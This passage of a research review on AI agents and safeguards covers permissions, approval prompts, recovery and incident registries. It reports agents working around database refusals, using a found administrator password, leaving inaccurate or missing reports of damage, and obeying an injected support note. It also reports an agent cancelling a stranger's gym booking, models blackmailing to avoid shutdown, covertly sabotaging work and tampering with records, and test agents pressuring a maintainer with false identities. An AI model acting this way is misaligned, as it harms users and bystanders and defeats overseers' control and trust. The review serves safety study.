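Much of this result follows from how the researchers defined the settings. Their least-privilege account could not create, restructure or delete tables, so it was bound to prevent those mistakes. It could still delete and change rows, because an ordinary application has to do both. The denylist failed against commands written to get past it, and its perfect score on mass changes is unsurprising because the same people wrote its rules and the mistakes in the same week.

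Neither setting stopped the script from cleaning up the live data instead of the test data. The account was allowed to delete rows in both places, and the command looked the same in each.

### What the live agents destroyed

With default access, permanent loss ranged from 0 of 432 trials on Cassandra to about 15 percent on MySQL and SQLite. The agents on Cassandra were no more careful and destroyed protected records in 62 trials, but Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before anyone empties or deletes a table, and the researchers could restore all the lost records from those snapshots. This result is partly post hoc. The trials had not tested recovery as planned, so the researchers later replayed the agents' commands and ran the recovery within seconds.

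The figure for MySQL may be too high for a normal server. MySQL keeps a change log by default, but the test software loaded the data with logging off and cleared the log before each trial. On a server with a complete log, the owner might have been able to rebuild the data.

In more than half of the trials with a permanent loss (215 of 392), the agent deleted only the backup copy of the orders, and the originals survived. Often it was following the instruction to remove everything not on the list. The researchers therefore made a second, post hoc count of trials in which original records were lost. The next table gives both counts for the eight products with user accounts, out of 432 trials each (431 for ClickHouse with default access).

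| Product | Any protected record, default access | Any protected record, least privilege | Original records, default access | Original records, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ClickHouse | 17 | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| Kafka | 49 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| MySQL | 66 | 30 | 31 | 29 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 22 | 21 | 21 |
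| Valkey | 57 | 1 | 48 | 0 |

On four of the products, least privilege made almost no difference to the loss of original records, although it seems to help a great deal in the first pair of columns. It mainly stopped agents from deleting the backup table, while most losses of original records came from agents deleting or changing rows, which the account still allowed.

Some of those losses came from prompt injection. One support note contained an instruction for automated assistants to delete every cancelled order and not mention it. On PostgreSQL, this note accounted for 11 of the 21 trials that lost original records with default access, and for about as many under least privilege. Agents also worked around commands the database had refused. In the disk space task, they deleted rows from a table after the database had refused to empty or delete it, in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of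 36 on MySQL.

Least privilege removed the loss on Valkey and Kafka because the agents could no longer run the commands that had caused most of it. Most of Valkey's losses came from a "flush" command, which empties an entire database. The size of the improvement on Valkey depends on the test layout. The researchers had put the live data in the database where every connection starts, so in 23 trials a flush meant for the test data emptied the live data.

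The agent results are less precise than you would expect from 432 trials per product, because each product had only 12 core tasks, in three wordings each, and repeated runs of a task nearly always ended the same way. The models were also small enough to run on one laptop, and on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey they completed only 8 to 26 percent of ordinary tasks with default access. A frontier model would probably make different mistakes, and perhaps fewer. Even among the four main models, permanent loss with default access ranged from 3.0 to 16.8 percent, about as much as it varied between products. But the recovery features don't depend on the model, so Cassandra would take the same snapshot whichever model, or person, deleted the table.

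The authors also have a stake in the subject, since they develop LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool, and offer a commercial product. The agents used a tool built on LibreDB Studio to list each database's contents, although it worked the same way in every setting. The authors disclosed this and released their records. They checked the automatic scoring themselves, with help from AI models, and report no independent human validation of it.

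### An administrator password in an application table

Least privilege restricts the account an agent is given, but the agent may find credentials for another account. Kaya and colleagues stored an administrator's name and password in one of the shop's database tables to see whether agents with restricted accounts would use them. The agent's task was to remove a table that its own account could not delete. No agent found the password in 288 trials, so the preregistered test did not measure whether agents would have refrained from using it. In 127 of those trials, the agent tried to log in under names it had guessed, such as "admin" or "root", and the database refused every attempt.

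In a post hoc count across all 4,032 main trials with restricted accounts, the agent encountered the password in 106 trials and used it in 24. Of those 24 cases, 18 came from a task that asked for a new field in the orders table, which the restricted account could not add. The agent had a legitimate assignment, was refused and found a way around the refusal, much as the PocketOS agent did. Two of the 24 cases ended in permanent loss.

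Qwen3.5-9B used the administrator's password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B did so in 4 of 34. The databases correctly refused the restricted account, but they accepted the administrator's password because it was valid. The rates of use can't be generalised to other models, but the result means that an owner should look for credentials in the data an agent can read, as well as reviewing the agent's own account.

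### Finding out what needs restoring

Before an owner can restore anything, someone has to know what is missing. The agents had a tool for reporting what they had done, and the researchers compared each report with the actual changes. In at least 149 (20 percent) of the 739 trials with damage, the agent left no usable account of it. In 123 trials it wrote no report, nearly always because it had reached the limit of 15 turns. At least 26 of the other 616 reports missed or denied the change.

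The 20 percent figure is a post hoc correction. The preregistered measure gave 23 percent, but the researchers read the 49 reports their software had marked as wrong and found 23 of them accurate. They did not reread the reports that had passed, so some of those may also be misleading. In most of the problem cases the agent said nothing, and a higher turn limit might make such cases less common. The researchers advise comparing the state of the database before and after the agent's work instead of relying on its report.

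### How an approval prompt is supposed to work

Approval can prevent damage that permissions allow. In the refund example, the agent's software would show the worker the order number and amount the model proposed, and wait for her approval before running the tool. She would compare these details with the customer's complaint and could refuse if the agent had picked the wrong one of two orders.

An approval prompt helps only if it contains the details that distinguish a good action from a bad one, and many prompts leave them out. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual choice for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol as "Allow Once" or "Always Allow". "Always Allow" approves the tool regardless of what the agent later does with it. If a user always allows file searches so that the agent can find a price list in the sales folder, the agent can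 also search their entire home directory. If one tool can both list and delete files, a standing approval covers both.

Asking every time avoids this, but it produces many prompts, nearly all for harmless actions. Suppose one prompt in 500 is dangerous. A user who approves everything without reading will be right 499 times, save time on each, and get no warning that the habit is unsafe until the dangerous action goes through. Li and colleagues call the result consent fatigue, in which people click "Allow" by reflex or grant a permanent permission to stop the prompts.

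ConLeash, a permission system for AI agents, gives users narrower choices in its prompts. A user could permit searches within the sales folder, for example, and the software would ask again only when the agent tried to go outside it. On 50 real agent sessions, ConLeash caught 278 of 291 attempts to exceed an approved limit. In a trial with 16 people, participants chose lasting permissions with such limits 3.5 times as often as they chose unlimited ones under the ordinary prompts. A trial of this size can show that the idea is usable, but finding out whether people still read the prompts after several months would take a much longer study.

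### What users of Claude Code approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains the largest published set of figures on how people use approval. It reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, slightly more than the 93 percent the company had reported earlier, but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Users will evidently disagree with the agent when they have a whole plan to consider, although a plan may also give them more to disagree with. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

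Most requests may deserve approval, so Anthropic also tested how people respond to a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

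The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own data at risk, and some may have approved the command because they assumed it was harmless. The 13.6 percent may therefore be too low for engineers working on their own systems. Real users, however, may see far more than 50 prompts in a week. The setting alone doesn't easily explain the drop during a session, since testers in long and short sessions worked in the same environment.

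Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its product. In "auto mode", a separate automated check, called a classifier, reviews each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Willison accepts that this is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that the remaining 11 percent would still have run. Adding the testers' judgement would have helped very little, because they refused only 6 of the commands that the classifier allowed.

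Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap. The comparison also relied on a model to grade the sessions. Anthropic, which sells the product, produced all these results and still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

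### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users seem to supervise agents less by approving actions and more by interrupting them. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.

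Interrupting an agent can be a reasonable way to supervise work that is easy to correct, such as editing a draft or writing unreleased code, but it does not protect against a single destructive command.

Most agent actions may not need approval in advance. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls by its business customers' agents and judged that 0.8 percent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If software asked for approval only before irreversible actions, a user would see about one prompt for every 125 actions and might read each one more carefully. At that rate, though, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would take 80 irreversible ones.

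A Claude model made these classifications from the context of each call, without data on what happened next in the customer's systems. It also classified 73 percent of calls as having some human involvement. Anthropic treats that figure as an upper limit because it found in manual checks that the model sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none. Half of the calls were for software engineering, so the share of irreversible actions could be much higher for an agent that handles payments or customers' messages.

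Asking for approval only before irreversible actions also requires the software to recognise them. Whether a deletion is final depends on the service that receives the request, and the agent's software may not know how that service handles deletions.

### Code review when the volume triples

Software companies have long required another kind of approval, in which a colleague reviews an engineer's proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this practice at one software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

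Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment but the same number of reviews with comments. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

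This looks like the same drift towards routine approval, but the available measures of quality did not get worse. The revert rate, which is the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, fell slightly. Engineers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI-written changes received about 9 percent more human comments than comparable changes by the same author in the same month. If careful human review had been catching many serious faults, the company would probably have had to undo more changes after halving it.

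He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage. Reverts and quick fixes don't capture defects that nobody has noticed yet or code that becomes harder to maintain. The company may also have used AI mainly for safer changes, and automated review may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. The study doesn't cover agents acting directly on live systems, where nobody can test a change before it takes effect.

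Other evidence also suggests that reviewers are writing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 rate for pull requests that used AI, and to 46 percent for the others. Since both fell, AI use in a particular change can't be the whole explanation. Using AI for review may not solve the problem of review volume. Survey results in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) don't support the idea that it does, and the paper's interviews suggest that teams may adopt AI review because they are already overloaded.

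### Railway's 48-hour window

Recovery doesn't depend on anyone judging the action correctly beforehand. After the deletion, Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, changed its service to better support recovery. Abdelwahab explains that, at the time, a customer who deleted a storage volume by hand on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program's request through Railway's programming interface deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. Railway had designed this interface for scripts that engineers had written and checked, and the agent used it with the same kind of token as those scripts.

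Railway now delays deletions requested through either route. After a valid request, it keeps the data for 48 hours, during which the owner can cancel. It also delays the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab summarises the principle as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

A delay gives people time to react even when the agent needs only one command, which an alarm or approval after the fact cannot do. The delay helps only if they notice the damage before it ends. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, the 48 hours run out at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before staff return on Monday morning. PocketOS's customers noticed the missing bookings the next day, but a company might not miss an old archive for months. ClickHouse, one of the databases in the study by Kaya and colleagues, keeps a deleted table for only eight minutes by default, so an owner who takes ten minutes to notice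 is too late.

The agent must also be unable to skip the delay. ClickHouse has an option that deletes a table immediately, and Railway's old API in effect bypassed the delay on its website. Railway can delay the deletion of a whole volume, but if an agent logs in to the database and deletes individual rows, Railway receives no request that it could delay. The owner needs database backups to recover those rows.

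Even a complete recovery leaves some harm, as it did for PocketOS's clients. Restoring an entire database to an earlier point can also erase legitimate work done since then, a problem that grows the longer a mistake goes unnoticed.

### Leaked data and the limits of each safeguard

Backups can't restore the secrecy of leaked data. If injected text makes an agent send customer records to an outsider, restoring the company's database doesn't remove the outsider's copy. Changing a stolen password makes it useless, but some leaked information, such as a patient's diagnosis, can't be changed. Anthropic's scale for grading harmful sessions reflects this difference, since a leak of a company's entire source code scores 10 out of 10 and the deletion of rows from a production database scores 7.

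An agent can leak data without an attacker. In one session inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automated check blocked the attempt. The database study did not measure leaks because Kaya and colleagues planned that part of the scoring but never built it.

The table sets out how each safeguard affects harm from injection, confident error and speed.

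| Source of harm | Narrower permissions | Approval by a person | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Limit what an attacker can make the agent do, but leave open any action the task needs. | Stops the action if the person recognises it as wrong. A plausible request may pass. | Restores deleted or altered data. Cannot recall leaked data. |
| Confident error | Rule out some destructive commands, such as deleting a table. The agent can still delete the wrong rows or refund the wrong order. | Works best when the prompt gives details that the person can check independently of the agent's explanation. | Reverses the mistake if someone notices it while a backup or delay still allows it. |
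| Speed | Cap the total damage however slowly people react. | Holds the agent to the approver's pace. The protection weakens as prompts become routine and ends when the user turns them off. | Can reverse thousands of changes together, but may also erase legitimate work done since. |

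## What the incident records can and cannot show

Every loss and flaw described so far became known because someone published it. Several groups of researchers have collected hundreds of such reports. Counting them cannot yet show how often agents cause harm or whether broad permissions make the harm worse, but the reports do show which kinds of failure have hurt someone and which ones researchers have mostly only demonstrated.

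### Building the Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry by searching 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026.

Each record needs a source that the team could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. The team set aside 52 leads that did not meet this requirement. A quotation proves that someone made a claim, but some details of the claim may still be false. One curator classified the records, and a second person checked all 487. The second person could see the existing labels, so the check does not measure how often two people working independently would have agreed.

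Each record covers one event or campaign, regardless of how many victims it had, so a theft from 1,000 developers counts the same as one deleted folder.

### Realised harm and the route to publication

Kumar and colleagues sorted the records by how each event became public. The right-hand columns cover only the 336 records in which a system built on generative AI took the action itself.

| How the event became public | All records | With realised harm | Generative agent acted | With realised harm |
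|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) | 56 | 44 (79%) |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 (95%) | 38 | 34 (89%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 (1%) | 164 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) | 78 | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 487 | 184 (38%) | 336 | 81 (24%) |

Of the 92 records of failures without an adversary, 44 concern physical machines such as self-driving vehicles, so the narrower count matters most for this group. The pattern is the same in both counts.

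Most public evidence on prompt injection comes from demonstrations. Researchers usually find an injection flaw before anyone is known to have exploited it, so it enters the registry as a disclosure or demonstration. Only 5 of those 285 records involve realised harm. Some of the attacks in the wild also used injection, but the published tables do not count them separately. Unprompted errors, by contrast, usually become public because they have already hurt someone.

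Neither figure is a rate. Suppose the refund agent makes 200 mistakes in a year, staff catch 199 of them before any money leaves, and a newspaper reports the last one. The registry would contain only that one failure, and the share of failures that caused harm would be 100 percent. The 1 percent for disclosed flaws also doesn't show that injection is a small risk, because researchers report flaws so that developers can fix them before an attacker uses them.

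The classes can also be hard to separate. In one research demonstration, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented. One of the two disclosures with realised harm involved an exposed release token and appears to be the Cline case. If so, the clearest example of an injection flaw that led to a real victim is recorded as a disclosure rather than an attack in the wild.

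A few publishers with many records also affect the totals. One security research site, Embrace The Red, is the main source for 75 of the 336 records in the narrower count, and none of those 75 involves realised harm. Without them, the share with realised harm rises from 24 to 31 percent, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40 percent. If the site published twice as much next year, the registry's share of records with harm would fall even if agents were no safer.

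### Why harm seems to rise with autonomy

Kumar and colleagues also recorded how independently each agent was acting. In the narrower count, the share of records with realised harm rises from 8 percent for assistants to 54 percent for fully autonomous systems. This is weaker evidence against letting agents act alone than it appears, because the share of records that describe real-world events rises almost in parallel. In the table below, real-world events are attacks in the wild and failures without an adversary.

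| Autonomy | Records | Realised harm | Real-world events | Harm in real-world events | Harm in disclosures and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval for important actions | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 (31%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 (56%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

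At every level of autonomy, most real-world events involve harm, but almost no disclosures or demonstrations do. The share of a group's records that involve harm therefore depends mainly on what proportion of them are real-world events. Assistants look safe largely because 76 of their 83 records come from researchers looking for flaws.

Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every autonomy group had the same mix of disclosure classes. The adjusted shares were 42 percent for assistants, 41 percent for agents that need approval, 34 percent for semi-autonomous systems and 45 percent for fully autonomous ones. The steady rise therefore disappears, but the adjustment is unreliable because the group that needs approval has only one or two records in some classes.

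This does not show that autonomy is harmless. Fully autonomous systems may account for more real-world events because they cause more of them. If so, the adjustment removes part of the effect it was meant to isolate. To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many systems of each kind were in use and what work they did.

### What an injection benchmark leaves out

The registry can also show which failures a test does not cover. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, one of the benchmarks Muruaga used to test his permission system. InjecAgent combines 17 user tools with 62 attacker instructions for a total of 1,054 cases, and in every case the attacker's instruction arrives in a tool's result. They matched the cases to three of the registry's 12 settings: 434 to workplace assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents.

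An agent could resist all 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent and still delete the wrong database. InjecAgent was designed to measure resistance to injection, so a good score doesn't show that an agent is safe in general. To cover failures without an adversary, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the system's state, the agent's permissions and the means of recovery, without using any malicious text. A tester could leave two orders open for the refund agent, raise its token's limit, or remove its ability to reverse a payment.

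Some newer tests already do part of this. SABER includes tasks without an attacker, and the database study by Kaya and colleagues varied the permissions and compared the products' recovery features. The audit covered only InjecAgent, so it does not show how common the gap is across benchmarks.

### The missing permissions

The registry's field for the tools each agent could use is marked "unknown" in all 487 records, so the records cannot show whether over-privilege makes incidents worse. Press reports describe what an agent did and sometimes name the credential, as with the PocketOS token, but they seldom list everything else the credential allowed.

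Information about safeguards is nearly as scarce. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not establish how the safeguards performed, and companies rarely announce that a control worked. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the public website for the data, lists what an agent "could touch" and whether a safeguard held as details the registry records, but the records often lack this information.

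The authors also have a commercial interest, since they work for Anaconda, which they disclose sells agent-security products. Enkrypt AI holds the copyright to the website. Security vendors benefit when agents look dangerous, which could affect how the authors search for incidents and classify them. Their refusal to count a proof of concept as harm works against that interest. They plan a correction process independent of their employer, but it was not yet running when they froze the data.

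### Two other collections

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, assembled 62 incidents to test a theory of how companies should govern agents. They took 35 from the AI Incident Database, 26 from companies' and researchers' own accounts, and one from a repository at MIT. To be included, an incident had to involve an agent that planned and used tools over several steps, and the account had to explain how the failure happened. They excluded physical robots and laboratory benchmarks but included demonstrated attacks on products in use, so not every incident involved an actual loss.

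Telukunta and colleagues divided the causes into four layers: the individual agent, groups of interacting agents, human supervision, and the operation of the whole system. The individual agent was the primary layer in 52 incidents (84 percent), and at least one other layer contributed in 51 (82 percent). The 84 percent figure follows largely from a coding rule that assigns each incident to the earliest layer that could have stopped it. They acknowledge this, and say they had expected more primary failures in groups of agents and in human supervision.

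The second result depends on unreliable judgements about contributing layers. Two AI models from different companies coded the incidents, and on average only 17 percent of the contributing layers named by either model were named by both. The models also often disagreed about whether a system counted as an agent, so the second model's work led the researchers to expand the collection from 50 incidents to 62.

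Telukunta and colleagues count 37 incidents in 2025 and 11 in the first seven months of 2026, about half as many per month, although they describe the record as "accelerating". The lower count does not show that agents became safer, because reports take time to reach a database and the use of agents probably grew.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied how failures affect the people who use or encounter an agent. They selected 950 candidates from 3,754 records in the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and kept the 695 that involved a deployed agent and an actual failure or harm that arose between the agent and people. In a random sample of 280 records they had not selected, 23 met these criteria, which suggests that they missed about 230 in all.

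Wang and colleagues define an agent broadly enough to include chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot. A person took part in each step in 453 incidents, and the agent took the lead in 242. The researchers identified 12 types of failure, and an incident could involve more than one. All 12 occurred in both groups.

Several incident types concern delegated privileges. In 261 incidents, the agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated, and in 44, an old permission or delegated decision extended into new activities. In another type, with 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. This type accounted for 22 percent of high-autonomy incidents, where the agent took the lead, and about 1 percent of the others. The difference is consistent with the argument about how much time people have to stop an agent, but Wang and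 colleagues draw no inference from such gaps, partly because the high-autonomy incidents are mostly more recent.

The incident records also include cases of harm from manipulated agents, though public evidence of such harm is thin. An attacker who gained access to a trading agent's dashboard used deceptive prompts to obtain cryptocurrency worth about $106,200. A financial company's agent reportedly exported 45,000 customer records after receiving a request worded as routine administration.

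### Where the collections agree

| | Agent Incident Registry | CASE | Human-agent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents or records | 487 | 62 | 695 |
| Actual failure or harm required | No | No | Yes |
| Physical machines | Included | Excluded | A few |
| Who classified them | One person, checked by another | AI models, with one author settling disagreements | Two people |

All three teams warn that public records give a distorted picture of how systems fail in use. They also agree that harm seldom comes from the model alone, and that permissions, missing checks and poor recovery options contribute. Their findings are not independent, because all three collections draw on the AI Incident Database and each team designed its categories with such causes in mind.

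Published accounts can also be one-sided or out of date. Wang and colleagues attribute the AWS outage to Kiro without mentioning Amazon's denial. They also use PocketOS as an example of destroyed backups, although Railway later recovered the data.

Overlap between databases cannot show how many incidents are missing. Wang and colleagues compared 20 incidents from one repository with 16 from another, all with "agent" in the title, and found six in both. If the two lists were independent random samples of the same events, the total would be about 20 × 16 / 6, or 53. But both lists are likely to include famous incidents and will miss those that companies kept quiet, so the true total is probably higher by an unknown amount.

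### What a rate would require

A rate divides the number of harmful events by a measure of exposure taken from the same systems:

rate = harmful events / exposure.

Suppose several online shops pool a year of records, which show that agents with one-task tokens issued 3 million refunds and caused 9 incidents, while agents on shared service accounts issued 500,000 refunds and caused 6. The shared accounts had the higher rate, at 12 incidents per million refunds compared with 3 for the one-task tokens. A list of incidents alone, which omits the number of refunds, would make the tokens look worse.

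The right measure of exposure depends on the risk. Confident errors should be counted against the number of actions the agent took, and injections against the number of outside texts it read. Agent-hours, especially unattended ones, matter for harm that builds up until someone intervenes. To test the effect of over-privilege, researchers would also have to compare agents doing similar work, including agents that never caused an incident, and know which permissions each agent held and which its work required.

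A record with no incidents shows that incidents are rare only if it covers many actions. If no incident occurs in n independent actions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A shop that has issued 10,000 refunds without an incident therefore cannot rule out a rate of 300 incidents per million refunds.

Some exposure data exist. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic estimated that 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. It also measured working time in Claude Code, where the typical turn lasted about 45 seconds and the longest 0.1 percent exceeded 45 minutes by early January 2026. But the study did not count harm, and Anthropic could not reliably group the sampled calls into sessions or tell whether some actions were simulated. Dividing the registry's harmful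 records by these calls would be meaningless because the records and the calls come from different systems.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines near misses as events that could have caused harm but did not. Records of them would show how often a safeguard or good luck prevented harm, but near misses rarely become public. Public accounts of any incident also omit much of the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives examples of such evidence, including an agent's browser history and its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces as it works.

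A confidential reporting scheme could collect some of this evidence. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Nvidia and Cisco, published a draft for one, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invites comments on the draft. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report incidents and certain near misses, and would preserve the agent's tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. These records would supply the permissions information that the Agent Incident Registry lacks. However, the draft offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details.

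SAFE is modeled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, and NASA warns that those reports cannot show how common a problem is. The same would be true of SAFE unless its members also disclosed how many agents they run and how much those agents do. A single company can start measuring how often its own agents cause problems without such a scheme. The online shop already knows how many refunds its agent has issued, under which credential, and how many its staff later had to reverse.

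## The same access held by an agent and by a person

The shop could use those records to compare its agent with its support staff if both had the same access. Suppose the shop gives either an employee or an agent a support account that can read and change 200,000 customer records and issue refunds of up to $200. Either could cause harm with it because of a deceptive message, a mistaken belief or a harmful aim.

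| Bad start | | Employee | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive message | How it begins | A fraudulent email or call convinces her. | Text in a complaint or document redirects the model. |
| | What might interrupt it | Her own suspicion, or a call to a colleague. | The model's resistance to injection, or a check outside the model. |
| | How far it spreads | Usually no further than her own work. | To any copy that reads similar text, and to later sessions if the agent stores it. |
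| | What the logs show | Permitted actions under her name. She can explain what convinced her. | Permitted actions. The cause appears only if the software saved what the model read. |
| Mistaken belief | How it begins | She misreads a policy or confuses two orders. | The model does the same, often without signalling doubt. |
| | What might interrupt it | Hesitation, or a colleague who notices. | An approval prompt, a cap or a customer's complaint. |
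| | How far it spreads | One record at a time until someone corrects her. | Possibly to every copy with the same instructions. |
| | What the logs show | Permitted actions that look like ordinary work. | The same, perhaps with the model's reasoning text. |
| Harmful aim | How it begins | Greed, a grievance or pressure from outside. | A user's harmful request, or a goal that the model pursues by forbidden means. |
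| | What might interrupt it | Conscience, fear of punishment or a watchful manager. | Refusal learned in training, monitoring or limits on access. |
| | How far it spreads | As far as she can go without attracting attention. | As far as the account, and any other credential it finds, will allow. |
| | What the logs show | Perhaps little, if she works slowly. | The commands, perhaps alongside a misleading summary. |

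Text injected into an agent's stored notes may take effect weeks later. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. An agent's score on an injection test is therefore weak evidence of how often delayed attacks would succeed.

### The gym waiting list

An agent can also overstep without malice or factual error. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in August 2026 that a man named Andrew had asked his agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude through the open-source program OpenClaw, to book him into a morning class at his gym. The agent found that it could book much further ahead than the gym's rules allowed.

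Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the agent whether he could move up. According to the agent's reply, quoted in Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so the agent had "tested" this on the person in first place, and Andrew was now third. He asked it to undo the cancellation, but it could not. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* contradicts the agent's message, stating that Andrew took first place himself.

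The public account comes from Andrew and his agent, and the developer of the booking software had not responded to Engadget's request for comment. If the account is accurate, a real person suffered a small harm. The agent's message suggests it knew the reservation belonged to someone else. It erred by treating a question as permission to experiment. A receptionist asked the same question would probably have answered it without removing anyone from the list.

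The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes this as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. Narrower delegation might not have helped. Andrew had no right to cancel other people's reservations, so he could not have delegated one, but the gym's server accepted the request without checking. What the agent could do depended on that missing check as well as on the access Andrew gave it. ASD therefore advises companies that build online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly.

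### Harmful aims: the 2025 experiments and after

Most evidence about harmful aims in agents comes from tests. In 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which models from many developers sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did this up to 96 percent of the time, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely in the same evaluation. The 96 percent figure therefore no longer describes current Claude models, and the evaluation did not measure how often deployed agents blackmail anyone.

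The later score of zero is also limited evidence, because a model can learn to pass a particular test. When Anthropic trained a model on examples of good behaviour in scenarios very similar to its tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to 3 percent when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, worked equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out a model taking catastrophic action on its own.

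Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used simulations to search for new failures. In one scenario, the harmful aim came from the user, a company founder who wanted his agent to help hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none. A dishonest manager who needs an employee's help risks being refused or reported, and an obedient agent removes that risk.

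In another scenario, the model itself objected to an experiment it was supposed to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered secretly, though most sometimes intervened without permission and told the team. These rates don't predict how the models behave in deployment, because Lynch and colleagues looked for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models. Gemini also remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that the situation might be a test.

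### The UK AISI runs of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with agents built on seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

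AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. Errors in some prompts also led agents to believe the challenge could not be solved within its permitted scope, although some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions. AISI does not yet know how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

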